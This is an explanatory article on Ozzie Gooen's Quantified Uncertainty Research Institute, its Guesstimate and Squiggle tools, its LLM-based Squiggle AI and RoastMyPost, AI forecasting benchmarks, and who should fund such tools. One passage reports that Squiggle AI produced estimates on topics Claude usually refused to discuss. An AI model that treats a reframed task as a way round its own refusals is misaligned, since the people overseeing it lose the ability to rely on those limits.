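# Ozzie Gooen and QURI on who should pay for AI forecasting and reasoning tools

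## Who is Ozzie Gooen, and what did QURI build?

Ozzie Gooen is a programmer and researcher who has spent most of the time since 2015 building software for reasoning about uncertain quantities. In 2019 he founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit based mainly in Berkeley, California, and ran it until June 2026. He works on epistemics, the methods people and institutions use to form beliefs and judge what is true or likely. The newer part of this subject, AI for epistemics, uses AI to help people reason, forecast and decide better.

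It is unclear who should pay for such work. Companies already sell AI models that can research a question and write up an answer, and because customers want reliable answers, these companies have an incentive to make the models reason well. If that incentive is enough, a donor who funds a reasoning tool is paying for something companies would have built anyway, perhaps a year later. But some useful tools may never cover their costs, because they have few users or because most of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing. Those tools won't exist unless donors fund them.

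Gooen's record is relevant to who should pay for AI forecasting and reasoning tools because he started a business, then ran a nonprofit for about seven years. The nonprofit's main product grew directly out of the business's. This is only one case in a small niche, but the two ventures are easy to compare.

### From Guesstimate to Squiggle

The first tool was Guesstimate, a web spreadsheet that Gooen released in the last days of 2015, about four months after quitting his job to build it. People use it for Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of an unknown quantity from several simpler guesses. For instance, one could estimate the number of piano tuners in New York from guesses at the city's population, the share of people who own a piano, and the number of pianos one tuner can look after. Gooen intended it mainly for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out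 how to do the most good with limited money and time. They rely heavily on cost-effectiveness models, which are calculations of how much good an action does for its cost. Gooen wrote in his launch post, *Guesstimate* (2015), that the inputs to such estimates are often very uncertain, and that people rarely calculate how uncertain the output is.

A cell in Guesstimate can hold a probability distribution instead of a single number, showing the values a quantity might take and how likely each one is. The user types a low figure and a high figure, which become the 5th and 95th percentiles. Guesstimate then combines the cells by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each input, does the calculation, and repeats this many times (about 5,000 in the first version). The spread of the results shows how uncertain the answer is. FlowingData's *An uncertain spreadsheet for estimates*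 (2016) explained that people without such a tool tend to treat each unknown as an exact average, or to multiply all the worst cases together and then all the best cases, and that both methods mislead. Monte Carlo software already existed in 2015, but most of it came as expensive Excel plug-ins or as statistical packages that take a long time to learn.

Guesstimate also drew interest outside effective altruism. Online Journalism Blog's *A new data journalism tool* (2016) welcomed it as a way for reporters to stop presenting shaky figures as firm ones. For the launch post, Gooen had rebuilt an estimate by the careers charity 80,000 Hours of how much influence a British politician has. A reader commented that the final range looked too narrow, and suspected that two of the inputs were plain numbers without ranges. Gooen agreed that it looked narrow. He replied that if the model did have too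 little uncertainty, the tool had already revealed something that was hard to see when the estimate was an article.

Guesstimate did not grow into a lasting business. In 2017 Gooen joined the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-run prospects. According to QURI's *About*, the nonprofit was formally created in 2019, Gooen moved to it full time in 2020, Squiggle was first released publicly in 2022, and QURI absorbed Guesstimate in 2023.

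QURI's early projects were about forecasts, meaning probabilities for events or distributions for quantities that can later be scored against what happened. *Introducing Foretold.io* (Gooen, 2019) presented Foretold, a registry where people could post questions, predict the answers and receive scores. Foretold accepted distributions of any shape, while most forecasting sites at the time took only yes-or-no questions or fairly simple ranges. It also let groups keep their questions private. Gooen had talked to several effective altruist organisations that made internal forecasts, and almost all of them kept these in Google Docs. Early uses of Foretold included internal predictions at the Future of Humanity Institute and a tournament on the results of a survey of effective altruists. Users could also set up bots, which were scored separately, though this option mattered little in 2019.

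QURI next built Metaforecast, a search engine for other people's existing predictions. Nuño Sempere, QURI's researcher, led the project, which had taken a few weeks. Sempere and Gooen (2021) reported in *Introducing Metaforecast* that it covered more than ten platforms and about 2,100 active questions, some 1,200 of them on Metaculus. The sources were hard to compare. A question with 2,000 predictions deserves more trust than one with three, but it is less clear how a question with three predictions compares with a betting market where people have traded £1,000. QURI settled on ratings of one to five stars, based on the judgment of volunteers who knew the platforms. The search also included 17,000 public Guesstimate models. That figure is one of the few hard numbers on how much use any of these tools got, but it counts models rather than people, and many were probably quick experiments.

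QURI spent most of its later effort on Squiggle, a free, open-source programming language for calculating with probability distributions. Squiggle builds on the way Guesstimate users write ranges, but its models are text rather than grids of cells, so an author can define a calculation once and reuse it, keep a history of changes, and build models too large for a spreadsheet. People write, run and share the code on a website called Squiggle Hub. QURI's *Announcing Squiggle Hub* (2023) described the language and site as a middle path between spreadsheets and programming environments. In one imagined use, a researcher publishes her estimates of the value of work on AI policy and on biosafety, a donor uses them in his own model for choosing where to give, and his figures update when she revises hers. This was still a plan at launch, because models could not yet import one another.

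Squiggle's users were mostly researchers and grantmakers in and around effective altruism. The most ambitious was the FTX Future Fund, which used Squiggle to estimate the value of its grants until the fund shut down when the FTX cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. Several other organisations in the movement built models, many of them private, and tended to use the software in bursts with months in between. Gooen said Squiggle had fewer users than he would have liked.

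QURI's team was tiny throughout. Sempere worked on research for a few years, and Slava Matyuhin, a software engineer, joined in 2022 to develop Squiggle. A 2023 prediction-market question, *How much money will QURI raise from Sep 2023 to Dec 2024?*, listed Gooen and Matyuhin as QURI's only full-time staff. By the last year, the team was mainly Gooen.

### What a Squiggle model does

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to buy a messaging subscription for its staff. All the figures here are illustrative. Somebody guesses that the subscription will save each worker between 1 and 4 hours a month. An hour of work is worth $40, and the subscription costs $9 per worker per month. In Squiggle the model takes four lines:

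```
hoursSaved = 1 to 4
valueOfHour = 40
price = 9
benefitPerDollar = hoursSaved * valueOfHour / price
```

All the uncertainty is in the first line. In Squiggle's *Dist* documentation, "to" is shorthand for a lognormal distribution with the first number as its 5th percentile and the second as its 95th. Someone who writes "1 to 4" is therefore 90% sure that the true value lies between 1 and 4, with a 5% chance that it is lower and a 5% chance that it is higher.

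A quantity has a lognormal distribution if its logarithm follows the bell curve. The quantity is always above zero, and its distribution is symmetrical in ratios rather than differences. The median here is therefore 2 hours, which is double the low figure and half the high one, rather than their midpoint, 2.5. The mean is slightly higher than the median because the distribution has a long upper tail. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln 2 / 1.645, or about 0.42, so the mean is 2 × exp(0.42² / 2), or about 2.19 hours.

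Multiplying by $40 and dividing by $9 gives the result:

| | Hours saved per month | Benefit as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 1 | 4.4 |
| Median | 2 | 8.9 |
| Mean | 2.19 | 9.7 |
| 95th percentile | 4 | 17.8 |

These values are exact. Squiggle estimates them by simulation, with 1,000 samples by default, so the mean from a single run will usually be within about 0.3 of 9.7.

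Someone working with single numbers would probably use 2.5 hours as the estimate and conclude that the subscription is worth 11 times its price. That is somewhat too high, and the buyer can't see from it that the true figure could easily be 5 or 15. Only the range shows that the subscription is a bargain even at the low end and that the uncertainty therefore doesn't affect the decision. Gooen argued in the 2015 discussion that a model can make it obvious that further information is worth nothing and that it is time to stop estimating and decide.

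A range is more useful when there are two uncertain inputs. If the value of an hour is "25 to 64" dollars instead of exactly 40, multiplying the two low figures gives a benefit of 2.8 times the cost, and multiplying the two high figures gives 28.4. But if the two guesses are independent, the chance that both come out below their low figures is only 1 in 400, so the 90% interval for the result is much narrower, about 3.8 to 20.5.

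There is a catch in the notation. "To" does not accept zero or negative numbers, so anyone who writes "1 to 4" has ruled out the possibility that the messages distract people and cost them time. A user who takes that possibility seriously can write this instead:

```
hoursSaved = mixture(1 to 4, -1, [0.8, 0.2])
```

This puts an 80% chance on the original guess and a 20% chance on each worker losing an hour a month. The mean benefit falls to about 6.9 times the cost, so the tool still looks clearly worth buying. But a reader who saw only that average would miss the one-in-five chance that the firm pays $9 a month per worker and loses another $40 of work.

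Squiggle does not improve the guesses themselves. It calculates forward from them and, unlike heavier statistical languages, cannot revise them in the light of data. Somebody still has to think of the distraction problem, choose the 20%, and write the code. QURI later used language models for some of this work. Squiggle AI, released in January 2025, uses a language model to write Squiggle code. It relies on scaffolding, which is the software (prompts, checks, databases, interfaces) that developers build around a model to fit it to a task. RoastMyPost, released in December 2025, uses language models to review blog posts. By 2026, according to the Foresight Institute's grant page *Ozzie Gooen*, Gooen's main project was LongtermWiki, a knowledge base on the organisations and debates in AI safety.

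### Maintenance mode

On 19 June 2026, Gooen (2026) announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* that the institute would stop developing new software and doing new research. He was leaving to start work on AI safety at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind the following week.

He gave his reasons briefly. He had recently felt "particularly constrained by compute budgets", presumably meaning the cost of running AI models at the scale he wanted. He had also grown more concerned about short timelines, the prospect that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years. Google DeepMind then offered him a job, and after much deliberation he judged that taking it had a higher expected value for him than continuing QURI. He did not say that companies had made QURI's tools unnecessary or that the nonprofit model had failed. He thought it possible but unlikely that he would return full time.

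Guesstimate, Squiggle Hub and RoastMyPost will stay online. QURI will pay for hosting, apply security updates and review outside code contributions, as time allows, but it plans no major changes. It is closing Foretold and Metaforecast, neither of which had worked for some time.

QURI no longer has any full-time employees and will not hire anyone new. Gooen remains president of the board, and a couple of part-time contractors are staying on. When a commenter offered to take QURI over, Gooen replied that, beyond the software, there was little to take over except a simple brand and a niche community that knew its history. The software is cheap to run, and donors have already committed enough money to cover servers, upkeep, legal costs and bookkeeping for at least four years. Gooen expects those costs to fall.

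## What did Gooen expect of language models, and what did QURI's AI tools show?

In June 2024 Gooen posted long notes arguing that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, could take over most of the work that Squiggle leaves to people, and much of forecasting too. He called the notes a rough brainstorm, and many of the claims are guesses. Some of these claims can now be checked, because QURI spent the next two years trying out parts of the idea and other groups have since measured how well AI can forecast.

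### The 2024 argument

Gooen uses "epistemic process" to mean any set of procedures for analysing something, usually something uncertain. Both a journalist working alone and a repeatable system of many people and programs would count. In an LLM-based epistemic process, language models do much or all of the work. He thought such a process might start with models doing about a tenth of the labour and then increase their share.

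Suppose somebody wants to know whether the United States will have more than 500 gigawatts of solar power by the end of 2030. A model first has to write a question with a definite answer, which means deciding whether rooftop panels count and whose figures to use. It then gathers data, such as the capacity the country added in past years. If an expert is likely to know something unpublished, the system could email her and offer to pay for an answer.

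Next it builds a numerical model. In a made-up example, the country starts 2026 with 250 gigawatts and adds the same amount, somewhere between 30 and 70, in each of the next five years. The total passes 500 only if the yearly addition is above 50. If "30 to 70" means what it does in Squiggle, the chance is about 37%.

The forecast need not be 37%, because the calculation leaves out tariffs, tax credits and much else. Gooen suggested trying several very different approaches and combining the answers. In 2031 a model resolves the question by looking up the official figure. For questions with no official figure, such as whether people will generally consider a project a failure, he proposed naming a fixed LLM system as judge in advance and averaging 20 of its runs. Forecasters could give it invented futures beforehand to see how it would resolve the question. In the last stage, the system presents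 the forecast, which might be a chart for one reader and a paragraph for another. If people trust the system enough, the forecast could go straight into software that acts on it.

Gooen claimed that LLMs could do all or almost all of these jobs, though not necessarily cheaply or well. He didn't expect the result to look like a forecasting tournament. Tournaments have prizes and strict rules because people need a reason to compete, while a model can produce a forecast whenever somebody asks for one. This makes it practical to forecast questions nobody would run a contest on, such as whether one firm's project will go over budget.

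He also thought LLMs would be much easier to study than people. A researcher can save one version of a model and question it again later, run it hundreds of times, let colleagues test identical copies, or change one instruction and keep everything else the same. She can also restrict a model to older documents to see what it would have predicted five years ago, which is impossible with a person. The model may have learned the outcome in training, however, which weakens this test. Gooen accepted the problem and thought people should rarely test LLMs on events from before their release. Scaffolding also reduces the advantage over studying people, because a large system of prompts, databases and search tools changes often and is hard to copy.

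Gooen expected automation to be gradual, as with self-driving cars, where systems first give light assistance and later handle most cases but occasionally need a person. He therefore preferred to ask what share of the work models were doing rather than when they would beat humans. He also predicted that bots would slowly come to dominate open forecasting sites such as Metaculus and Manifold, and worried that human forecasters would leave.

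One commenter thought it was a big leap from forecasting to making decisions. He doubted that LLMs could write good conditional questions about the options in a complex decision, or judge them accurately, or that anyone would use the answers. He told a story in which the US has failed for two decades to get a foreign government to sign an agreement, and a forecast puts the chance of success within a year at 10%. A new American ambassador visits every member of parliament and tells each one that the US will owe them for their public support. A year later the government signs. The commenter didn't believe a model would have thought of this. He proposed giving forecasters a list of options, some from people and some from LLMs, to see whose options win.

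Gooen replied that LLMs can come up with ideas and search the web as people do, and he asked for a concrete task where people would clearly do better. He granted that people would be hard to beat at some kinds of invention for some time, but thought that much strategic work is more generic, like hedge fund research. Forecasting systems could also be useful when people supply the options, but this doesn't answer most of the objection. The 10% in the story may have been a good forecast of what would happen without the new plan.

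### Squiggle AI

QURI's main attempt to automate estimation was Squiggle AI. Gooen (2025), in *Introducing Squiggle AI*, explained that even highly skilled experts had struggled with the basic programming in QURI's tools and often made errors in their models. Fermi estimates seemed a good job for LLMs because they follow simple patterns and reuse common assumptions. A user typed a question in plain English, and the software took the model, at that time Claude 3.5 Sonnet, through four steps:

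1. Generate: the model writes a first version of the Squiggle code, including some tests.
2. Fix: the software runs the code. If there is an error, the model tries to repair it, and this repeats until the code runs.
3. Update estimates: the model looks at the results and changes the code if a test fails or a number looks suspicious.
4. Document: the model explains the variables and assumptions and tidies the code.

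The user could repeat the last two steps several times or skip them, and if a change broke the code, the code went back for fixing. Claude had little built-in information about Squiggle, so QURI supplied about 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of documentation. QURI also collected common LLM mistakes and wrote ordinary code to catch some of them. Each step had its own instructions because the model tended not to follow parts of very long prompts.

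A full run of Squiggle AI cost $0.10 to $0.35, usually took between 20 seconds and 3 minutes, and typically produced a model of 100 to 200 lines. Gooen wrote that building a model used to take him 2 to 3 hours and now took 10 to 30 minutes. This is his own impression of a tool he had helped build, though the difference is large. Thirty people outside the team had done 168 runs in recent months. At no more than $0.35 each, those runs cost at most about $60 in model fees, so nearly all the expense of Squiggle AI was the months of work on the scaffolding.

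One published example compared restoring Notre-Dame Cathedral with giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. It measured both in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poor health counts as a fraction of a QALY.

| Use of $1 billion | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|
| Notre-Dame | 9,000 | about $111,000 |
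| Against Malaria Foundation | 8 million | $125 |

The malaria charity comes out about 890 times better than Notre-Dame, so either figure could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the answer. The weak point is the conversion of the cathedral's value into QALYs, which the model based on benefits from tourism. Somebody who values Notre-Dame for its history or religious meaning would object to that step. The core of the calculation was only 12 lines long, so the step would be easy to find.

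Other results were less convincing. When asked about taboo activities for teenagers, Squiggle AI put the social benefit of smoking at $500 to $2,000 a year, which Gooen called clearly overconfident. He had published the estimate to show that the system would estimate things Claude usually refused to discuss. He also found that Claude tended not to say which of several decisions was best, but would readily estimate the effect of each and rank them.

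Overconfidence was the main fault. Gooen warned users not to trust the default ranges or the key assumptions, and noted that different runs on the same question often reached very different conclusions. He advised generating two to four models and editing them heavily. Agreement between runs did not make an estimate reliable either. When a reader asked about the EU rule that caps must stay attached to plastic bottles, Gooen first collected background information with a search tool. Two runs then agreed on a cost of about €5.1 billion and a gain of between 30 and 3,000 QALYs. He thought the answer reasonable as a first pass, but the hundredfold QALY range looked wildly overconfident to him if it was meant to include sea life.

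QURI had no formal evaluation of Squiggle AI, partly because tests were expensive and partly because nobody knows the true cost-effectiveness of most things. Sentinel (2026) has since built a benchmark for easier cases, which scores Fermi estimates that LLMs write in Squiggle against verified answers. One question is how much of the Grand Canyon the world's annual concrete production would fill. The verified answer is about 0.28%, but one model's code gave about 0.05%, with a 90% range of roughly 0.02% to 0.09%. The model got the canyon's volume right to within about 10%, but seems to have confused the weight of concrete with the weight of cement, which is about a seventh as much. The code ran without errors and the range looked suitably wide, so a user would have had no obvious reason to doubt the estimate.

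Roman Leventov, a commenter on the launch post, questioned whether any of this needed Squiggle. He argued that Marimo, an interactive Python notebook, could do the same job with PyMC, a Python library for probability models. He said PyMC might be somewhat more cumbersome for simple estimates, but it can also learn from data, and QURI would not have to maintain its own language and website. Gooen replied that promising projects often fizzle out, and that people had earlier urged him to build on other languages whose communities then shrank. He said Squiggle's interface suited this kind of estimate and QURI could change it easily. He added that Squiggle AI was fairly language-independent and could produce Python if users wanted it. This is a sensible defence of not switching in 2025, but it amounts to conceding that the useful part was the procedure around the model, not the language.

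### Later experiments

In February 2025 QURI offered $300 for the best Fermi estimate made with or without AI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the entries for surprise, relevance, robustness and quality, with surprise counting for 40%. *Evaluation Results* (2025) lists eight entries. The winner estimated that climate migration could lead to almost 300,000 extra patents, worth about $148 billion over 30 years. QURI had first announced a different winner, who lost first place but received $100 after a participant found an error in the scoring. Nobody checked whether the estimates were true, so the contest is better evidence of how few people wanted to try this than of what LLMs could do.

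In December 2025, QURI released RoastMyPost, a tool that reviews blog posts. It split each post into chunks and ran separate checks on its facts, logic, arithmetic, spelling, links and forecasts, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gooen (2025) said in *Announcing RoastMyPost* that it had a significant rate of false alarms and that people should use it to find possible problems for a human to review. QURI had also tried giving the models more freedom to plan their own checks, but this cost much more for little gain.

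Several users liked the tool. Aidan Kankyoku tried it on his own post and found that most of the criticisms he opened were misunderstandings. It flagged a sentence in his introduction as unsupported, although most of the post argued for it, and wrongly claimed that there are more farmed chickens than shrimps. Gooen agreed that the fallacy check was too aggressive, and guessed that the fact check had confused the number of animals killed with the number alive at one time. In another case, a few more searches would probably have found the right answer, at a higher cost. Kankyoku pointed out that confirming true statements is of little use to an author if the tool also rejects some true ones and rarely finds a false one.

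The same month, Gooen proposed "opinion fuzzing", which means asking many models the same question, with different wordings and simulated points of view, to study how the answers vary. A single model might give a probability of 65% for the solar question above, while answers from a larger sample could span 50 percentage points and show which assumptions matter. By his figures, 400 short calls cost from $0.11 to $3.80, depending on the model. Successful forecasting bots already used a simple version. The winner of a Metaculus contest in late 2024 ran two models eight times in total, dropped the two most extreme answers and averaged the rest. The idea is in slight tension with Gooen's 2024 claim that LLMs are easy to study because they are repeatable, since small changes in wording can change the answer a lot. It also can't help when every model makes the same mistake, which is quite likely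 when they were trained on similar data.

LongtermWiki went furthest towards full automation. LLMs wrote all of it, at about $3 to $6 for a basic page and $10 to $30 for a better one. The wiki shows that LLMs can now produce such pages cheaply, but it doesn't show whether the pages are accurate. Gooen warned that a percentage or grade without a citation might well be Claude's guess.

### How accurate are AI forecasters now?

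The faults of these tools come mostly from the models of 2024 and 2025, and AI forecasting has improved a great deal since then. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* still found the superforecasters modestly ahead. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the median of the superforecasters' forecasts on questions from prediction platforms, which need more judgment than questions about data series.

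Cassi's system is very close to what Gooen described in 2024. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, discards anything irrelevant, gets forecasts from several models, and uses another LLM to analyse their reasoning before it produces a final forecast.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputed the parity claim. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest, but its objections are reasonable. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, working largely alone and updating little, and the Forecasting Research Institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Some of the platform questions can be settled from sports or climate records. The AI systems may also be copying market prices. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. The institute itself listed the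 age of the human forecasts as a caveat and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids most of these problems. Each season, ten of its professional forecasters answer new questions, which they can discuss with each other. Metaculus hides their forecasts from the bots and compares their combined forecast with that of the ten best bots. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals' probability for it. Zero is a tie, and −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

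| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant lead for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals were still ahead, but by far too little to rule out luck, though this does not prove that they and the bots are equal. For the spring season, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) gave a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is consistent with a small human lead but not with one close to the 2025 gap. In July, Good Judgment had cited the professionals' large lead on Metaculus in its own favour, but the spring results, published in September, made that argument out of date.

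Individual professionals do a little better than you would expect from the team scores. In the summer season, four of the ten beat every bot, according to Wilson. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so picking good bots matters more than having many.

Gooen's forecast of gradual automation has held up fairly well, though progress between mid-2025 and spring 2026 was faster than "gradual" suggests. In August, de Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's open summer contest. A year earlier he had written that LLMs could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thought they were close. He works with an AI forecasting company, but the contest's rankings are public.

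He was also right that scaffolding would matter. In mid-2025 a plain model with a single prompt came second out of 96 bots on Metaculus, but in spring 2026 the best such bot came 18th out of 173. He had doubted that people would build good scaffolding for prizes under $50,000, but the whole prize pool that spring was $50,000, and hobbyists made seven of the ten best bots. The advantage from scaffolding may not last. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general-purpose models are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

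These contests test only one stage of Gooen's process, mostly on questions that someone else wrote and that resolve within months. Alexander noted that both human and AI forecasters have kept underestimating AI progress, the subject many of QURI's users care about most. In summer 2026, these forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, but AI did solve one.

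Decisions also depend on conditional forecasts, such as what will happen to crime if a city cuts its police budget. Cost-effectiveness models make such forecasts when they estimate what a donation would change. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement, but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters. The 2024 commenter was therefore right to doubt AI's conditional forecasts, at least for the models of the time. His other doubt, about inventing new options, is harder to assess. De Neufville changed his mind about AI forecasters partly because LLMs had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics, which makes it hard to argue that they only recombine what they have read. But success in mathematics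 doesn't show that they can devise a diplomatic strategy, and neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus contest tests whether the systems can propose a plan.

Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal cause and effect. A party might win an election because the economy is already bad, and the economy might then stay bad whoever is in power. To study this, the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

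## Which tools can pay for themselves?

Gooen has doubted since at least 2019 that enough people would pay for the tools he most wanted to build. He explained why in online comments in 2019, 2024 and 2026, and his reasons changed a little each time.

### Why QURI was not a company

In 2019, while working on forecasting software at the Future of Humanity Institute, Gooen wrote that he did not plan to turn this work into a business in the foreseeable future. He was commenting on a list of grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports effective altruist projects. He had spent a lot of time around startups, and in almost every case he knew of, the founders had set aside their experimental and charitable aims for profit. He had once hoped that Guesstimate could be a business and also help effective altruists, but most of the realistic sales plans were for tools built for a single industry.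 He thought an app for probability distributions in real estate, for example, would sell far better than a general tool but be "quite useless for EA causes".

A property developer deciding whether to buy a site, for example, will pay for software that handles uncertain building costs and rents, because a bad purchase can cost her millions and she can use the same model for the next site. To keep her as a customer, the company selling the software adds local price data, lease terms and reports in the format her bank requires. A charity researcher comparing malaria nets with vaccines needs none of this. The company may never decide to drop him, but it always has a more profitable use for its programmers' time.

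*How would your project use extra funding?* (Tremlett, 2024) invited charities to explain what they would do with more money, and a reader worried that QURI's kind of work ought to be for-profit and independent of effective altruism. Gooen replied on 21 November 2024 with his second and fullest answer. Three of its six points were about the market. He said that turning Guesstimate into a business had looked very hard without a major change of direction. The market for numeric tools was narrow, so a business was perhaps possible but would be very hard to scale. He added that venture capitalists would push the company towards whatever made more money, and if it didn't grow quickly, it could be sold or shut down.

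The rest were about QURI itself. He thought its two people lacked the capacity and skills to run a successful company with enough slack to serve effective altruists too. He also wanted to be able to change focus quickly as AI changed. And effective altruists usually wanted quite different things from what companies would pay a lot for.

A tool that is "hard to scale" might still pay for itself. Gooen put QURI's budget for 2025 at about $262,000. At a hypothetical price of $10 a month, about 2,200 subscribers would have covered it, which is not many for a web tool. But QURI's users worked in occasional bursts, so a monthly subscription would have suited them badly. And a company with 2,200 subscribers would not interest a venture capitalist.

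Gooen's example of the investor route was Causal, a London company that made modelling software. Three weeks after Causal was sold, he wrote that it had taken venture capital, partly shifted to financial modelling, and then been bought. Lucanet's *Causal, key player in the financial planning and analysis (FP&A) market* (2024) confirms that Lucanet, a German maker of software for finance departments, acquired Causal in October 2024 and planned to keep the service running for its 300 or more customers, all "finance leaders". Abdaal (2024), in *Causal joins the Lucanet Group*, announced the deal on a website that offered templates for software revenue, headcount, and deciding whether to buy or rent a home. The home-buying template suggests that Causal had once aimed at a wider public.

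Gooen was broadly right, but Causal is a weaker warning than it sounds. Its chief executive, Taimur Abdaal, said it had been "on a great trajectory as a standalone product", according to MergerLinks (2024). As a seller, he had reason to say so, and the companies did not disclose the price, so it is hard to tell whether the investors did well. But the product survived and had paying customers. If anyone lost out, it was the people who wanted a general modelling tool.

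By June 2026 Gooen had another reason. In the comments under *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he repeated that the market was small and that chasing revenue would probably have hurt his main goal of helping researchers. He added that Squiggle might not offer enough to support a large company now that language models were much more powerful, "changing the trade-offs around decision tools". He didn't elaborate, but the likely problem is competition from chatbots. Guesstimate had few cheap, simple rivals when it came out. Today someone who wants a quick simulation can ask the chatbot she already pays for to write it in Python and run it. She would be paying extra for Squiggle only because its code may be easier to read and check.

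Cheap programming also helps anyone who sells a niche tool, because a product that costs less to build needs fewer customers. It helps less with finding those customers, and Gooen said in the same reply that a company would have looked more promising if he had had clear cofounders to handle the business side. He was also much more motivated to work with nonprofits than to pursue corporate sales. These are good reasons for Gooen not to have started a company, but they are weak evidence about whether somebody else could have made one work.

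### What Gooen expected companies to build

Gooen was more optimistic about selling forecasts made by AI. In his June 2024 notes, he wrote that making much money directly from human forecasters is hard, but that it would be much easier with AI systems because software can query them whenever a decision comes up. His examples included unusual insurance cases, server operations, quarterly changes in a firm's accounts, the length and cost of projects, and the choice of language model for a task. He noted that hundreds of startups were already working on collecting and managing data.

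He also expected the systems with the most scaffolding to be centralised, because they need databases, interfaces and perhaps billing, which favours startups and in-house teams. Users might deal with only one or two such systems and ignore smaller competitors, even those with a few unusually good features. Gooen wrote that commercial firms would probably take the most obvious opportunities. He likely had tools like these in mind, though he did not say that companies would build each one.

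Eight months later he seemed much gloomier about demand. Gooen (2025), in *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, considered AI systems that could do the work of strategists, policy analysts and public intellectuals. He disagreed with people who had told him that such systems would be so valuable that technology companies were bound to build them well. He argued that few people reward accuracy. The most popular intellectuals, he wrote, are better at marketing than research, and good forecasting methods have remained niche for years. He guessed that if forecasts became 50% more accurate, many people would take a while to notice.

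He also thought that better judgment is often worth less than it seems. Conventional wisdom is usually decent. When leaders do make terrible decisions, the cause is often a conflict of interest or stubbornness, and someone has often already recommended the right move and been ignored. Organisations also succeed for reasons that have little to do with strategy, such as a monopoly or careful execution. In Gooen's made-up example, a company that improved its overall strategy by 20% might see only 0.5% more profit.

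Companies could profit from AI forecasts even though few people care about accuracy, because half a percent of profit is a lot of money for a large firm. A firm that earns $10 billion a year would gain $50 million from a strategy that raised its profit by that much, and it should be happy to pay a few million for that. But the firm can't tell whether it got what it paid for. If its profits typically vary by about 10% from year to year for other reasons, it would need about 1,600 years of results to distinguish a 0.5% improvement clearly from the noise.

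Suppose an insurer handles 100,000 unusual claims a year and loses an average of $100 on each through wrong decisions, with a standard deviation of $1,000. A forecasting tool would cut the average loss to $80, so it is worth $2 million a year, far less than the better strategy. But the insurer can use the tool on a random half of the claims and compare the average losses in the two halves. After about five months, each half contains 20,000 claims and the standard error of the difference is about $10. The $20 saving is twice that, so the seller has evidence to show the insurer.

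So Gooen's two arguments fit together fairly well. Companies have a reason to build forecasting tools where customers can measure the benefit, which is easy when decisions are repeated. But two of Gooen's examples of intellectual workers, management consultants and hedge fund managers, complicate this, and both can be very well paid. Clients can rarely check a consultant's accuracy, so they presumably go by reputation, and an AI company could sell general advice in the same way without being especially accurate. Hedge funds also make broad judgments, about politics and the economy, but they learn from market prices how well they did. Traders may therefore pay for accurate forecasts of one-off events even if most other people won't.

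### The case for starting a company

One reader of the 2019 thread suggested that Gooen could avoid the conflict by building the real-estate company first and then giving it a research arm. He cited Bell Labs, Xerox's PARC, and Bellroy, a wallet company whose success helped support the first version of the forum LessWrong. He argued that a profitable company would bring steadier revenue, prestige, and money for other people's projects. Another commenter replied that Bell Labs belonged to a huge company, while Gooen's project had one to three people and might need five or ten years before it could have "arms".

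The same commenter thought Gooen would be making a mistake by splitting his attention. The reader who had proposed the research arm replied that Steve Jobs had run Apple and Pixar at once. Gooen said he was flattered by the comparison but thought such success very unlikely. He had talked to hundreds of entrepreneurs and had arguably tried the business route twice. He was also planning over 10 to 30 years, partly because of when he expected advanced AI, and building a business first could easily take 6 to 20 years. A company founded in 2019 would therefore have begun to support serious research between 2025 and 2039. Gooen's reply looks better now than it did then, since he left QURI in 2026 partly out of concern that advanced AI might arrive soon.

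An April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum made a more general case for companies. It argued that nonprofits find it extremely hard to grow beyond about $30 million a year and get weak feedback, since few people complain about a free service. It also argued that founders who take investors' money use up less of the money available for doing good, because a charitable donor would probably have spent it on something else useful, while most investors would not.

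One commenter, who had chosen a job at a charity over founding a company, expected investors to ruin a company's good effects once it was big enough to have them. He cited BetterHelp, an online therapy company whose prices he found had almost doubled in five years. The post's author replied that large changes of direction are rare once a company is operating at scale. That may be true, but it doesn't address Gooen's account, in which the company has to change direction early because its original market is too small for it ever to reach that scale.

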